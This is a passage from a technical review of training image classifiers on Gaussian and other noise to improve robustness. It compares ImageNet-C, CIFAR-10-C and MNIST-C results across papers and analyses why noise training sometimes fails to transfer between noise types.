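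The gain on noise is surprisingly small for a network trained on noise, but only on the compressed ImageNet-C files, which both groups used for the scores above. When Ford and colleagues added the corruptions in memory, without compression, noise training raised average accuracy on the three noises from 39% to 67%. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although the two versions of the images look nearly the same to a person. The network had apparently adapted so closely to uncompressed noise that light JPEG compression undid most of the benefit.

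The in-memory tests also gave a higher overall average, 52.6%. This average leaves out motion blur, snow and frost as well as Gaussian noise, so it isn't comparable to the 49.5% that Rusak and colleagues reported.

Sampling the noise level is probably not why the network was so sensitive to compression. Rusak and colleagues used a set of five levels with a root mean square of 0.23, about the same as a uniform range from 0 to 0.4, and their ResNet-50 trained on it scored about 65% on the compressed noise files. The remaining possible causes are training from scratch, not leaving half the training images clean, and the network itself. Neither group changed these one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

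### Changing the noise during training

The recipes so far use the same noise distribution throughout training. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) instead uses a noise level $\sigma_t$ that changes with the training step $t$. For small Gaussian noise, changing $\sigma_t$ changes the strength of the curvature penalty described in the previous section. The approximation behind that penalty is unreliable at levels like 0.5, so it gives little guidance on how to schedule strong noise.

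The work also notes that late in training, when the network fits clean images well and their loss gradient is small, even slight noise can make the gradient much larger. With a constant learning rate, a noisy batch may move the weights much further than a clean one. The method therefore includes a step to stabilise the gradient's size. The fine-tuning recipe of Rusak and colleagues puts clean and noisy images in the same batch, so it does not alternate between large and small updates in this way.

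*FastDINOv2* (2025) adds patches of Gaussian noise only during the high-resolution phase of a curriculum that speeds up DINOv2, a method for training image networks without labels. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 57.5% for Gaussian noise and from 27.0% to 54.6% for impulse noise, but barely changed for Gaussian blur. The baseline used neither the curriculum nor the noise, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the noise's timing.

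### Why the best level differs between datasets

When half the training images were clean, the best noise standard deviation was 0.5 on ImageNet but 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Image size probably explains much of this difference. An object that fills the frame covers about 49 times as many pixels in a full-size ImageNet image as in a CIFAR-10 image. Averaging each 7-by-7 block of the larger image would shrink it to CIFAR-10 size and divide the standard deviation of independent noise by seven, from 0.5 to about 0.07 if clipping is ignored. A network can do something similar by combining neighbouring pixels, so a large image remains recognisable under noise that would make a small one unrecognisable.

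Results from Ford and colleagues are consistent with this. Their CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma=0.15$ labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. An ordinary network gets about 95% of clean test images right. On ImageNet, their noise-trained Inception-v3 scored 67.5% on uncompressed images with Gaussian noise, averaged over noise levels from 0.08 to 0.38, only about seven points below its accuracy on clean images.

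Image size cannot be the whole explanation, because MNIST images are smaller than CIFAR-10 images and the best noise level for them is still near 0.5. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, with thick strokes and little important detail, so they stay recognisable under more noise than a small colour photograph of a cat or a deer.

The choice of noise level also depends on the benchmark. The noise in CIFAR-10-C is much weaker than in ImageNet-C, so a search will tend to favour weaker training noise on CIFAR-10, even if stronger noise would be more useful in practice. The value 0.5 should therefore not be reused on a new dataset without a new search.

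### Searching without using the test corruptions

Such a search needs corrupted images, and most of the results above used the test corruptions themselves. Rusak and colleagues chose $\sigma=0.5$ this way, but the bias is probably small because they picked only one number from a short list. Inception-v3 also did slightly better at 0.5 than at 0.4, which suggests that the choice does not depend on one network, but that test used the same corruptions.

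Kireev and colleagues used the four extra corruptions to check the choice of perturbation size for three forms of adversarial training on two datasets. In five of the six cases, the search chose the same size as before. In the sixth, it chose a different size, but the test accuracy did not change. They argue that a search over one setting with few candidate values is unlikely to overfit.

That argument should hold for Gaussian noise too, but they do not report the check for $\sigma$. The four extra corruptions would also be an imperfect guide to the best noise level. One of them is speckle noise, so noise would make up 25% of the selection score, compared with 20% of the ImageNet-C average. Choosing $\sigma$ on them could favour a level that works well on noise but less well on other corruptions. Anyone who wants robustness to non-noise corruptions could leave out speckle noise and choose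 $\sigma$ on the other three.

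## Gains by corruption type

Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$ raises ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. About 60% of that gain comes from the three noise corruptions, which make up only a fifth of the benchmark. The table gives group averages calculated from the scores that Rusak and colleagues published for each corruption. They rounded the post-training scores to whole numbers, so the group averages may be off by a few tenths of a point.

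| Group | Ordinary (%) | Trained at $\sigma=0.5$ (%) | Change (points) | Share of total gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 26.7 | 58.0 | +31.3 | 61 |
| Blur (4) | 35.1 | 42.5 | +7.4 | 19 |
| Weather (4) | 46.1 | 47.8 | +1.7 | 4 |
| Digital (4) | 45.6 | 51.5 | +5.9 | 15 |

The ordinary network is 76.1% accurate on clean images and less accurate on corrupted ones. Training on noise removes almost two thirds of this gap for noise corruptions, a little under a fifth for blur and digital corruptions, and only about a twentieth for weather.

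The pattern is similar under mCE, which falls from 77% to 64%. The noise corruptions account for about 58% of that drop.

On the 12 non-noise corruptions, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's first five choices) rises from 63.2% to 68.3%. This gain is slightly larger than the 4.8-point gain in top-1 accuracy, so the training does more than promote correct labels that were already a close second.

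### The twelve non-noise corruptions

The next table lists these corruptions by gain at $\sigma=0.5$. It also includes the speckle and five-level networks, which Rusak and colleagues trained on weaker noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary (%) | Speckle (%) | Five levels (%) | $\sigma=0.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass | 27 | 32 | 33 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| JPEG | 53 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
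| Defocus | 39 | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| Frost | 38 | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| Zoom | 36 | 36 | 37 | 42 |
| Elastic | 45 | 47 | 48 | 50 |
| Motion | 39 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| Blur average | 35.1 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Weather average | 46.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| Digital average | 45.6 | 48.8 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

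Frosted glass, pixelation, JPEG and defocus account for nearly two thirds of the non-noise gain at $\sigma=0.5$, so the group averages combine quite different results. In the digital group, accuracy rises by ten points on pixelation but does not improve on contrast. In the weather group, it rises by six points on frost but falls on fog.

Accuracy on brightness has little room to improve, because the ordinary network already scores 68%. Accuracy on contrast and fog has plenty of room, but noise training doesn't help with either. The two-point loss on fog is too large to come from chance in the selection of test images, since ImageNet has 50,000 validation images. It could in principle come from chance in a single training run, but three networks that the same group trained on adversarially learned noise also scored 43% or 44% on fog.

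The speckle-trained network gains much less outside noise. Its average on the twelve non-noise corruptions is about 44.6%, up 2.3 points, and the three noise corruptions account for three quarters of its total gain. The five-level network is similar, with 77% of its gain coming from noise. Training with $\sigma=0.5$ mainly adds robustness to blur compared with either of them. It beats the five-level network by four points on blur, by less than two on digital corruptions and by half a point on weather. But it gains nothing on contrast, where both weaker recipes gain two points.

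Speckle training beats training on stylised images, which are ImageNet photographs redrawn in the style of other pictures, only when the benchmark includes noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that speckle training reaches 46.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 45.2% for stylised training. Without the noise corruptions, stylised training reaches 46.6% and speckle training 44.6%.

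### Other networks and handwritten digits

Inception-v3 shows roughly the same pattern. After training at $\sigma=0.5$, it gains 21 points on noise, 10 on blur, 4 on digital corruptions and 2.5 on weather. Noise accounts for about half of its total gain, compared with 61% for ResNet-50. Its accuracy rises slightly on fog, from 42.2% to 43.6%, and on contrast, from 41.0% to 43.3%. Both networks therefore gain little on weather, but only ResNet-50 loses accuracy on fog. Inception-v3 also differs on pixelation, where it gains only two points, perhaps because it already scored 57% before noise training.

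The gains are distributed very differently on the handwritten digits of MNIST-C. Fog alone accounts for about half of the 5.5-point gain, with accuracy rising from 50% to 91%. Accuracy on brightness rises from 88% to 98%. The two noise corruptions account for only about a twentieth of the gain, because the ordinary network already scores 98% on shot noise and 96% on impulse noise.

The 41-point gain on foggy digits is measured from one baseline and may not be typical. Rusak and colleagues also list two ordinary digit networks from other research groups, which score 23% and 79% on fog without any noise training, so accuracy on foggy digits evidently depends a lot on details of the network and its training. Still, the gain shows that noise training does not always reduce accuracy on fog, and that any such general claim applies, at most, to photographs.

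### CIFAR-10-C

Kireev and colleagues report that Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy on weather and digital corruptions. That result comes from adding noise to every training image, and adding it to only half of them gives a better result. The table shows both methods, with averages for each corruption group calculated from the paper's scores.

| Corruption | Standard (%) | All images noisy, $\sigma=0.05$ (%) | Half noisy, $\sigma=0.1$ (%) |
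|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass | 56.6 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| Defocus | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| Motion | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Zoom | 79.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Snow | 82.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| Elastic | 84.4 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
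| Noise average | 52.9 | 84.6 | 89.8 |
| Blur average | 74.8 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Weather average | 86.3 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| Digital average | 79.2 | 78.7 | 82.5 |

With the all-noisy recipe, the loss on weather corruptions comes from fog, where accuracy falls by 17 points, and the loss on digital corruptions comes from contrast, where it falls by 18. Excluding fog raises the weather average from 85.6% to 88.1%, and excluding contrast raises the digital average from 80.1% to 85.4%.

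Average accuracy on the four blurs rises by about a point, but only because accuracy on frosted glass blur rises by 19 points. The other three blurs get worse. Accuracy falls on seven of the twelve non-noise corruptions, including those three blurs.

Leaving half of each batch clean, and using the stronger noise that the search then selected, turns most of these losses into gains. The resulting network outperforms the standard one on all four blurs and the elastic corruption. It does worse only on contrast (by 10 points), fog (10 points) and brightness (2 points). These are also the three corruptions with the worst results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

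Training without random noise can also hurt performance on fog and contrast. The network that Kireev and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty and no noise lost five points on fog and eight on contrast.

The same appendix gives the standard network's accuracy on snow as 82.8% in one place and 84.7% in another. With the higher figure, the accuracy losses on weather corruptions would be about half a percentage point larger.

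The benefit of half-noisy training also grows with corruption severity. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, including noise, the gain on CIFAR-10-C rises from 3.4 points at the mildest severity to 17.9 at the strongest. On ImageNet-100, it rises from 2.9 points at the mildest severity to about 10 at each of the three strongest.

### Two verdicts on the same method

Rusak and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise "generalizes well" to non-noise corruptions. They present this as surprising because, by their reading, Geirhos and colleagues and Lopes and colleagues found no such transfer, and Ford and colleagues found only a very weak effect. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still states as an established result that training on particular corruptions fails to generalise to unseen ones.

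Part of the disagreement disappears when both sides use the same average. On corruptions other than noise, Ford and colleagues' network gained 4.0 points and Rusak's ResNet-50 gained 4.8, so it seems odd to call one gain weak and the other good.

The choice of average matters on CIFAR-10 too, where all-noisy training raises the 15-corruption average by 5.9 points but lowers the 12-corruption average by 0.7.

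How well noise training transfers to other corruptions also depends on the makeup of each batch and the noise level. On CIFAR-10, making only half of each batch noisy turns the 0.7-point loss into a 3.8-point gain. On ImageNet, training at $\sigma=0.5$ gains about twice as much on non-noise corruptions as speckle training does. A researcher who had tried only weak noise, or only all-noisy batches, could reasonably have concluded that the transfer was poor. According to Rusak and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than Rusak's group did.

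Half-noisy training produces similar gains on both datasets when fog and contrast are excluded. Average accuracy on the other ten corruptions rises by 6.2 points on ImageNet-C (from 42.2% to 48.4%) and by 6.5 on CIFAR-10-C (from 79.6% to 86.1%). The results differ mainly on fog and contrast, where CIFAR-10 networks lose about ten points each, while ResNet-50 loses two on fog and none on contrast. The standard CIFAR-10 network had more accuracy to lose, since it scored 88.5% on fog and 76.4% on contrast, compared with 45.8% and 39.1% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

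Gaussian training gains 4.8 points on the non-noise corruptions, reaching 47.1%, slightly ahead of stylised training at 46.6%. AugMix, a method that mixes several randomly edited versions of each training image, gains about eight points, reaching 50.4%. In Rusak and colleagues' own scores, the Gaussian-trained network is better than stylised training on six of the twelve non-noise corruptions, equal on one and worse on five: motion blur, snow, fog, contrast and pixelation. These scores don't support their claim that it is better on almost all of them.

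On ImageNet, training on noise seems to improve average robustness to corruptions, provided the noise is strong and half of each batch is clean. The average gain does not reliably predict the effect on any particular corruption. Users whose images suffer from compression or defocus can expect a useful gain, while those with foggy images should expect no gain or a small loss.

### Vision transformers

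The results so far come from convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and learns which ones to combine. Two papers from 2026 fine-tuned the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Gaussian noise and reached different conclusions about transfer.

*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* used one noisy epoch for every five clean ones. Averaged over five training runs, the transformer's mCE fell from 69.5% to 66.1%, or from 67.2% to 64.3% when the noise corruptions are excluded. If the two scores are plain averages over 15 and 12 corruptions, error fell by about 5.4 points on the noise corruptions and 2.9 on the others. The noise corruptions would then account for about a third of the total gain, a much smaller share than for Rusak's ResNet-50.

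The same recipe had little effect on a ResNet-50. Its mCE fell by 0.9 points both with and without the noise corruptions, so it improved about as much on noise as on other corruptions. Rusak's network, by contrast, gained 31 points on noise. The most likely reason for the difference is that noise had too little influence on the ResNet-50's training. The method uses noise in only one epoch out of six and shrinks each noisy update to 0.4 times the typical size of a clean one. In a test on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories), removing the limit on update size lowered the mCE from 47.5% to 43.1% but raised the error on clean images from 24.9% to 27.6%.

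The ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 89.1% in this paper, while Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7% for the same architecture. The paper's scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of other groups, but the changes within the paper are informative.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that the gains from training on noise did not transfer to blur. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 noisy images for up to ten epochs, training a separate model for each of ImageNet-C severities 1, 2 and 4. All three models improved on noisy test images, and the one trained on the strongest noise improved most. Their accuracy barely changed on images with strong Gaussian blur. Models trained on blur gained nothing on noise.

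On noise, fine-tuning improved top-1 accuracy the most and top-10 accuracy the least. The original transformer usually had the right label among its top ten choices, and fine-tuning moved it to first.

This is fairly weak evidence against transfer. Gao and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a real gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Their strongest training noise was about $\sigma=0.26$, and Rusak's results suggest that noise with $\sigma$ below 0.5 helps much less with blur. The training set was also tiny compared with the full ImageNet. The experiment does show that a short fine-tuning run on moderate noise can make a transformer more robust to noise while barely improving its robustness to other corruptions.

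### Photographs outside the benchmark

Gains on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions may not carry over to naturally difficult images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared robustness on synthetic tests with robustness on test sets that differ from the training data in natural ways. They found that robustness on the synthetic tests predicted robustness on the natural ones at best weakly. Training on more diverse data was the only method that helped on several natural test sets.

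*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) accepts that the usual synthetic benchmarks predict natural robustness poorly, but reports that carefully selected sets of synthetic corruptions predict it better. If so, scores on particular corruptions may be more useful than the ImageNet-C average.

Kireev and colleagues also tested their Gaussian-trained ImageNet-100 networks on two other image collections. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, for example because of unusual backgrounds or partly hidden objects. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, embroidery and other renditions.

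| ImageNet-100 network | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| All images noisy | 5.8 | 31.2 |
| Half noisy | 5.7 | 32.6 |

The half-noisy network gained 7.7 points on synthetic corruptions but did not improve on either collection. Its slight losses probably mean little, since differences of this size may well arise by chance. The all-noisy network lost two points on ImageNet-R even though it trained on almost invisible noise ($\sigma=0.001$).

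*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* reports slightly better results. Gaussian noise lowered the error on ImageNet-R from 63.2% to 62.4% for ResNet-50 and from 55.9% to 53.8% for the transformer. The transformer's gain is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, given five training runs for each setting.

Both collections measure whether noise training helps with unfamiliar images in general; neither was built to test grain, blur or fog. On real degradations, Kireev and colleagues cite one encouraging case, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in which better robustness to synthetic blur also helped on photographs with natural blur. Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$ improves accuracy on all four blurs in ImageNet-C but does not improve ResNet-50's accuracy on synthetic fog, so it is more promising for real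 blur than for real fog.

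## When training on one noise fails on another

A 2018 study found that a network trained on one kind of noise can recognise images with that noise better than people do, yet do no better than guessing on another noise that looks much the same. Two years later, Rusak and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian or speckle noise and found large gains on noises the networks had never seen. Both groups used ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, so the difference in results must come from the noise, the preparation of the images or the training recipe.

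Dodge and Karam (2017) found slightly earlier, in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, that training on one distortion can do little for another. They fine-tuned VGG16, a 16-layer network, on images with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Half of each batch stayed clean, and the noise level varied at random up to about 0.39 on the scale from 0 to 1. They scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against distortion level, where 1 is perfect. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, noise training raised the score on noisy images from 0.58 to 0.79 but the score on blurred images only from 0.35 to 0.40. On the larger Caltech256, it raised the noise score from 0.34 to 0.54 and left the blur score at about 0.2. Blur training on Caltech101 doubled the blur score to 0.71 but left the noise score at 0.58.

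Dodge and Karam chose noise and blur because they have opposite effects, with noise adding fine detail to an image and blur removing it. They propose combining three networks, trained on clean, noisy and blurred images, and using a small extra network to weight them. This combination scored 0.80 on noise and 0.72 on blur. A single network trained on both distortions came close, with 0.80 and 0.68, so one network can learn to handle both. These results don't show whether training on one noise helps with another, though one would expect transfer between noises to be much easier.

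### Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested that case in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They mainly wanted to compare networks with people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. They also trained versions of ResNet-50 from random weights on the ImageNet photographs in those categories, roughly a fifth of the full training set.

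They converted each photograph to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30%, so that every pixel value lay between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added either uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$ or salt-and-pepper noise that affected each pixel with probability $p$. During training, they drew $w$ or $p$ at random from eight levels, including zero.

The table gives accuracy at one intermediate test level for each noise, $w=0.35$ and $p=20\%$. Training on a single distortion lasted 100 epochs unless the table gives another number, and training on any mixture lasted 200.

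| Training images | Clean colour (%) | Clean greyscale (%) | Uniform noise (%) | Salt-and-pepper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour | 96.7 | 87.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 9.8 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise, 200 epochs | 11.2 | 12.8 | 89.8 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Uniform + clean colour | 97.9 | 94.0 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| Uniform + clean greyscale | 95.4 | 96.8 | 83.3 | 6.1 |
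| Uniform + reduced contrast | 72.3 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 6.3 |
| Uniform + salt-and-pepper | 10.2 | 11.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| Everything except salt-and-pepper | 95.9 | 95.1 | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| Everything except uniform | 95.5 | 94.8 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| (People) | 88.5 | 86.6 | 45.6 | not tested |

The network trained on uniform noise recognised 80.3% of the images with that noise, while people recognised 45.6%. The same network recognised only 6.2% of the images with salt-and-pepper noise, no better than chance. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did only slightly better than chance on uniform noise.

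The network trained only on uniform noise also fails on clean photographs, with an accuracy of 8.1% in colour and 9.8% in greyscale. One in eight of its training images had no noise, but those images were grey and had low contrast. Showing it greyscale images at full contrast was enough to bring its accuracy close to chance. A network that generalises this poorly would probably fail on almost any new kind of image, so its failure on salt-and-pepper noise is not, by itself, much evidence about how the two types of noise relate.

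When half the training images had uniform noise and half were clean colour photographs, accuracy on clean images recovered completely, but accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise stayed at 6.2%. Geirhos and colleagues also combined uniform noise with greyscale images, reduced contrast, two kinds of filtering, scrambled phases (which disrupt the layout of an image) and rotation. Accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise was between 5.4% and 6.3% every time. Longer training improved accuracy on uniform noise by more than nine points but did not change accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

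The network trained on both noises did well on both, so the skills needed to handle them are compatible. Training on a wide variety of distortions helped a little with an unseen noise. The two networks trained on every distortion except one noise reached 11.0% and 13.6% accuracy on the noise left out, far below the roughly 80% that a specialised network achieves. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distorted images may not be enough for general robustness, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

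### Transfer between the noises of ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C, by contrast, every form of noise training that Rusak and colleagues tested improved accuracy on every type of noise. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Test noise | Ordinary (%) | Trained on speckle (%) | Gaussian, five levels (%) | Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29 | 55 | 67 | 58 |
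| Shot | 27 | 58 | 65 | 59 |
| Impulse | 24 | 49 | 64 | 57 |

Speckle training raised accuracy on shot noise by 31 points, which is not very surprising because the two noises are so similar. Impulse noise, the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise, is a better test of transfer because it resembles speckle noise much less. Speckle training still raised accuracy on it by 25 points, about 60% of the gain from five-level Gaussian training. The network trained on Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.5$ scored only one point lower on impulse noise than on Gaussian noise.

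In the scaling test of Rusak and colleagues, the median length of the noise at first failure was almost the same for uniform and Gaussian noise. For the ordinary ResNet-50 it was 39.1 with uniform noise and 39.0 with Gaussian noise, and for the network trained on Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.5$ it was 74.9 and 74.8. Gaussian training therefore protected the network just as well against uniform noise, despite the different shape of the distribution.

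These results make it unlikely that uniform and salt-and-pepper noise are too different for transfer. Gaussian training adds 33 points on impulse noise, so if uniform noise is interchangeable with Gaussian noise, training on uniform noise should also help with impulse noise, at least at the strengths in ImageNet-C.

### How strong the noise was

Rusak and colleagues offer an explanation in one sentence of their literature review, where they write that the earlier group "considered vastly higher noise severities". They don't test this with an experiment, and the raw settings don't clearly support it either. The test level of $w=0.35$ corresponds to a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt3$, or 0.20, which is close to the third of ImageNet-C's five severities and well below the 0.5 at which Rusak and colleagues trained.

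Two details of the image preparation make the noise much more harmful than you would expect from this number. First, reducing the contrast to 30% weakens the image but not the noise, so restoring the contrast would multiply the noise by $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Second, the noise is grey, so it moves a pixel's red, green and blue values together. ImageNet-C draws separate noise for each colour value, so a network that averages the three colours reduces that noise by a factor of $\sqrt3$, but averaging does not reduce grey noise.

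Combining both corrections gives a simple rule. For a network that judges brightness by averaging the colours, the equivalent noise level on a full-contrast colour image is

$$\sigma_{\text{equivalent}}=\frac{w}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{1}{0.3}\cdot\sqrt3=\frac{w}{0.3}.$$

| Width $w$ | Standard deviation | After restoring contrast | Equivalent colour noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
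| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 (test level) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 3.00 |

These equivalents ignore clipping, so they are rough, particularly in the last rows. But the test noise was about three times as strong as the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38) and more than twice as strong as the training noise of Rusak and colleagues. It was stronger than both even without the correction for colour.

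The salt-and-pepper noise was extreme mainly in training. The test level of 20% falls within ImageNet-C's range, which replaces between 3% and 27% of the values, but the training levels went up to 95% and averaged 44%. The same percentage also does more damage in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment than in ImageNet-C, because they replaced whole pixels. ImageNet-C's impulse noise changes each colour value separately, so at 20% it replaces all three values of a pixel less than 1% of the time. Black and white dots also stand out far more in Geirhos and colleagues' images, where all the other values lie between 0.35 and 0.65.

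Rusak and colleagues are right that the noise was much stronger, but it is less certain that its strength caused the failure. A specialised network recognised about 80% of the test images, so they could still be classified. Training also included weaker noise: counting zero, half of the levels of uniform noise fall within ImageNet-C's range or below it, even after both corrections.

Strength could still matter in two ways. A network can perhaps handle mild noise by relying more on large shapes, which would help against any noise, while strong noise forces it to learn to remove that particular noise. The table of accuracies also includes only one, rather strong, test level for each noise, so a network with modest general robustness might have done well at $w=0.1$ and still have scored 6% at 0.35.

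### The other differences

The two experiments differ in much more than strength.

| | Training that did not transfer | Training that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Uniform or salt-and-pepper | Gaussian or speckle |
| Images under the noise | Greyscale, 30% contrast | Colour, full contrast |
| Clean images in training | None at full contrast, except in some mixtures | Half of each batch |
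| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on clean ImageNet |
| Categories | 16 | 1,000 |
| Test images | Saved without loss | Lightly compressed |

Other results make several of these unlikely as the sole cause. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 from random weights with noise in every image. It scored about 67% both on uncompressed Gaussian noise and on the average of all three noises, so it must have done about as well on shot and impulse noise. Neither random starting weights nor the lack of a clean half-batch therefore prevents transfer. The result also counts against the suspicion that compression in ImageNet-C makes the noises resemble one another. However, the training included noise levels close to zero, so it does not test strong noise alone.

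A small number of categories doesn't prevent transfer either. CIFAR-10 has only ten, yet the all-noisy network of Kireev and colleagues averaged 84.6% on the three noises, so it must have averaged at least about 77% on the two that weren't Gaussian. The noise in that experiment was weak, so noise strength may again explain why the result differs from that of Geirhos and colleagues.

Geirhos and colleagues varied only one of these differences themselves, the use of clean images, and adding clean images did not produce transfer. Their mixture of uniform noise and clean colour photographs closely resembles the half-clean recipe of Rusak and colleagues, except in how the noisy images were prepared. That difference might have made the clean images less useful. The noisy images were all grey and low in contrast, while the clean ones were colourful and high in contrast, so the network could easily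 have learned to treat them as two separate problems. The mixtures with greyscale and reduced-contrast images partly address this, because they include noise-free images that look more like the noisy ones, but they did not produce transfer either.

The remaining possible explanations are the strength of the noise and the grey, low-contrast format of the images. No experiment described here changes one without the other, and the format makes the noise effectively stronger. Strength seems the most plausible explanation, but this is an inference from which experiments worked, not the result of a controlled test. A fairly simple controlled test would be to repeat the 2018 training with $w$ no higher than 0.1 and $p$ no higher than 27%, or to run the Gaussian-trained ResNet-50 on the 2018 test images.

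Networks trained on strong noise can still generalise somewhat. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, fine-tuned VGG-19, a pretrained 19-layer network, on 16 categories with noise strong enough to challenge people. They mixed clean images, Gaussian noise and phase-scrambled noise, which has the smooth, cloudy structure of a natural scene. They measured strength by the signal's share of signal plus noise, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, and trained on shares as low as 0.2. The network became robust to both noises and outperformed all 20 human observers. They also report that noise-trained networks generalised "to some extent" to other distortions, including real visual noise. Because this network trained on two very different noises, the result doesn't show that either one alone would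 have been enough.

Their preliminary tests also agree with the 2018 results on clean images. Training at a single strong noise level improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on clean ones, and mixing in clean images solved this problem. A signal share of 0.2 worked best in the mixture. At 0.1 the task was too hard for the model to learn well, which suggests that the strongest noise levels used by Geirhos and colleagues may have made training harder with little benefit.

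### What could tie a network to one noise

The simplest candidate explanation is that noises change individual pixels differently, with many small shifts in uniform noise and a few large ones in salt-and-pepper noise, but the first layer of ResNet-50 may largely remove this difference. It computes weighted sums over windows of 7 by 7 pixels, and a sum of many independent disturbances roughly follows a bell curve almost regardless of how each one is distributed. If the weights in the window are of similar size, only the overall strength of the noise matters. This would explain why Gaussian and uniform noise were interchangeable in the scaling test.

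It makes the 2018 failure harder to explain, because the two noises had nearly the same overall strength at the test levels. Uniform noise had a standard deviation of 0.20. Salt-and-pepper noise moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.5 a fifth of the time, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.25}\approx0.22$. Filters that average over a window would respond similarly to both. The networks must have depended on something that averaging removes, such as differences between neighbouring pixels, or on small discrepancies that grew in later layers.

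Another possible cause is batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-50 that rescales each filter's output using that output's mean and variance. During training it calculates these from the current batch, but afterwards it uses stored averages. If the test images have different statistics, the stored values are wrong and every later layer receives badly scaled input. That could well explain why the noise-trained networks failed on clean pictures at full contrast. On these pictures, filters that respond to smooth shapes would produce outputs about three times as large as on the low-contrast training images, while filters that respond to fine grain would receive far less signal than usual.

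It explains the failure between noises less well. Both noises are independent from pixel to pixel, have similar strength and sit on the same kind of grey image, so the first layer's means and variances should nearly match. Larger differences could arise deeper in the network. One could test this by recalculating the stored averages on images with the new noise, without changing any weights, and seeing whether accuracy recovers. Geirhos and colleagues did not report this test.

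A network might also learn to remove the noise, and the best way to do so depends on the type of noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels works well for uniform or Gaussian noise. For salt-and-pepper noise, it is better to ignore the black and white dots and use the intact pixels between them, much as a median filter does. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels all have the value 0.6 and noise turns two of them white. Their average rises to 0.69, but their median stays at 0.6. Under uniform noise, no pixel is reliably intact, so a network that relies on intact pixels would have none to use.

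On this account, a network that had learned to ignore dots should fail on uniform noise, but a network that had learned to average should cope reasonably well with 20% salt-and-pepper noise. The measured accuracies were 10.2% for the first and 6.2% for the second, so the network that should have coped did, if anything, worse. Learned filtering may still play a part, but it would have to be more specialised than plain averaging.

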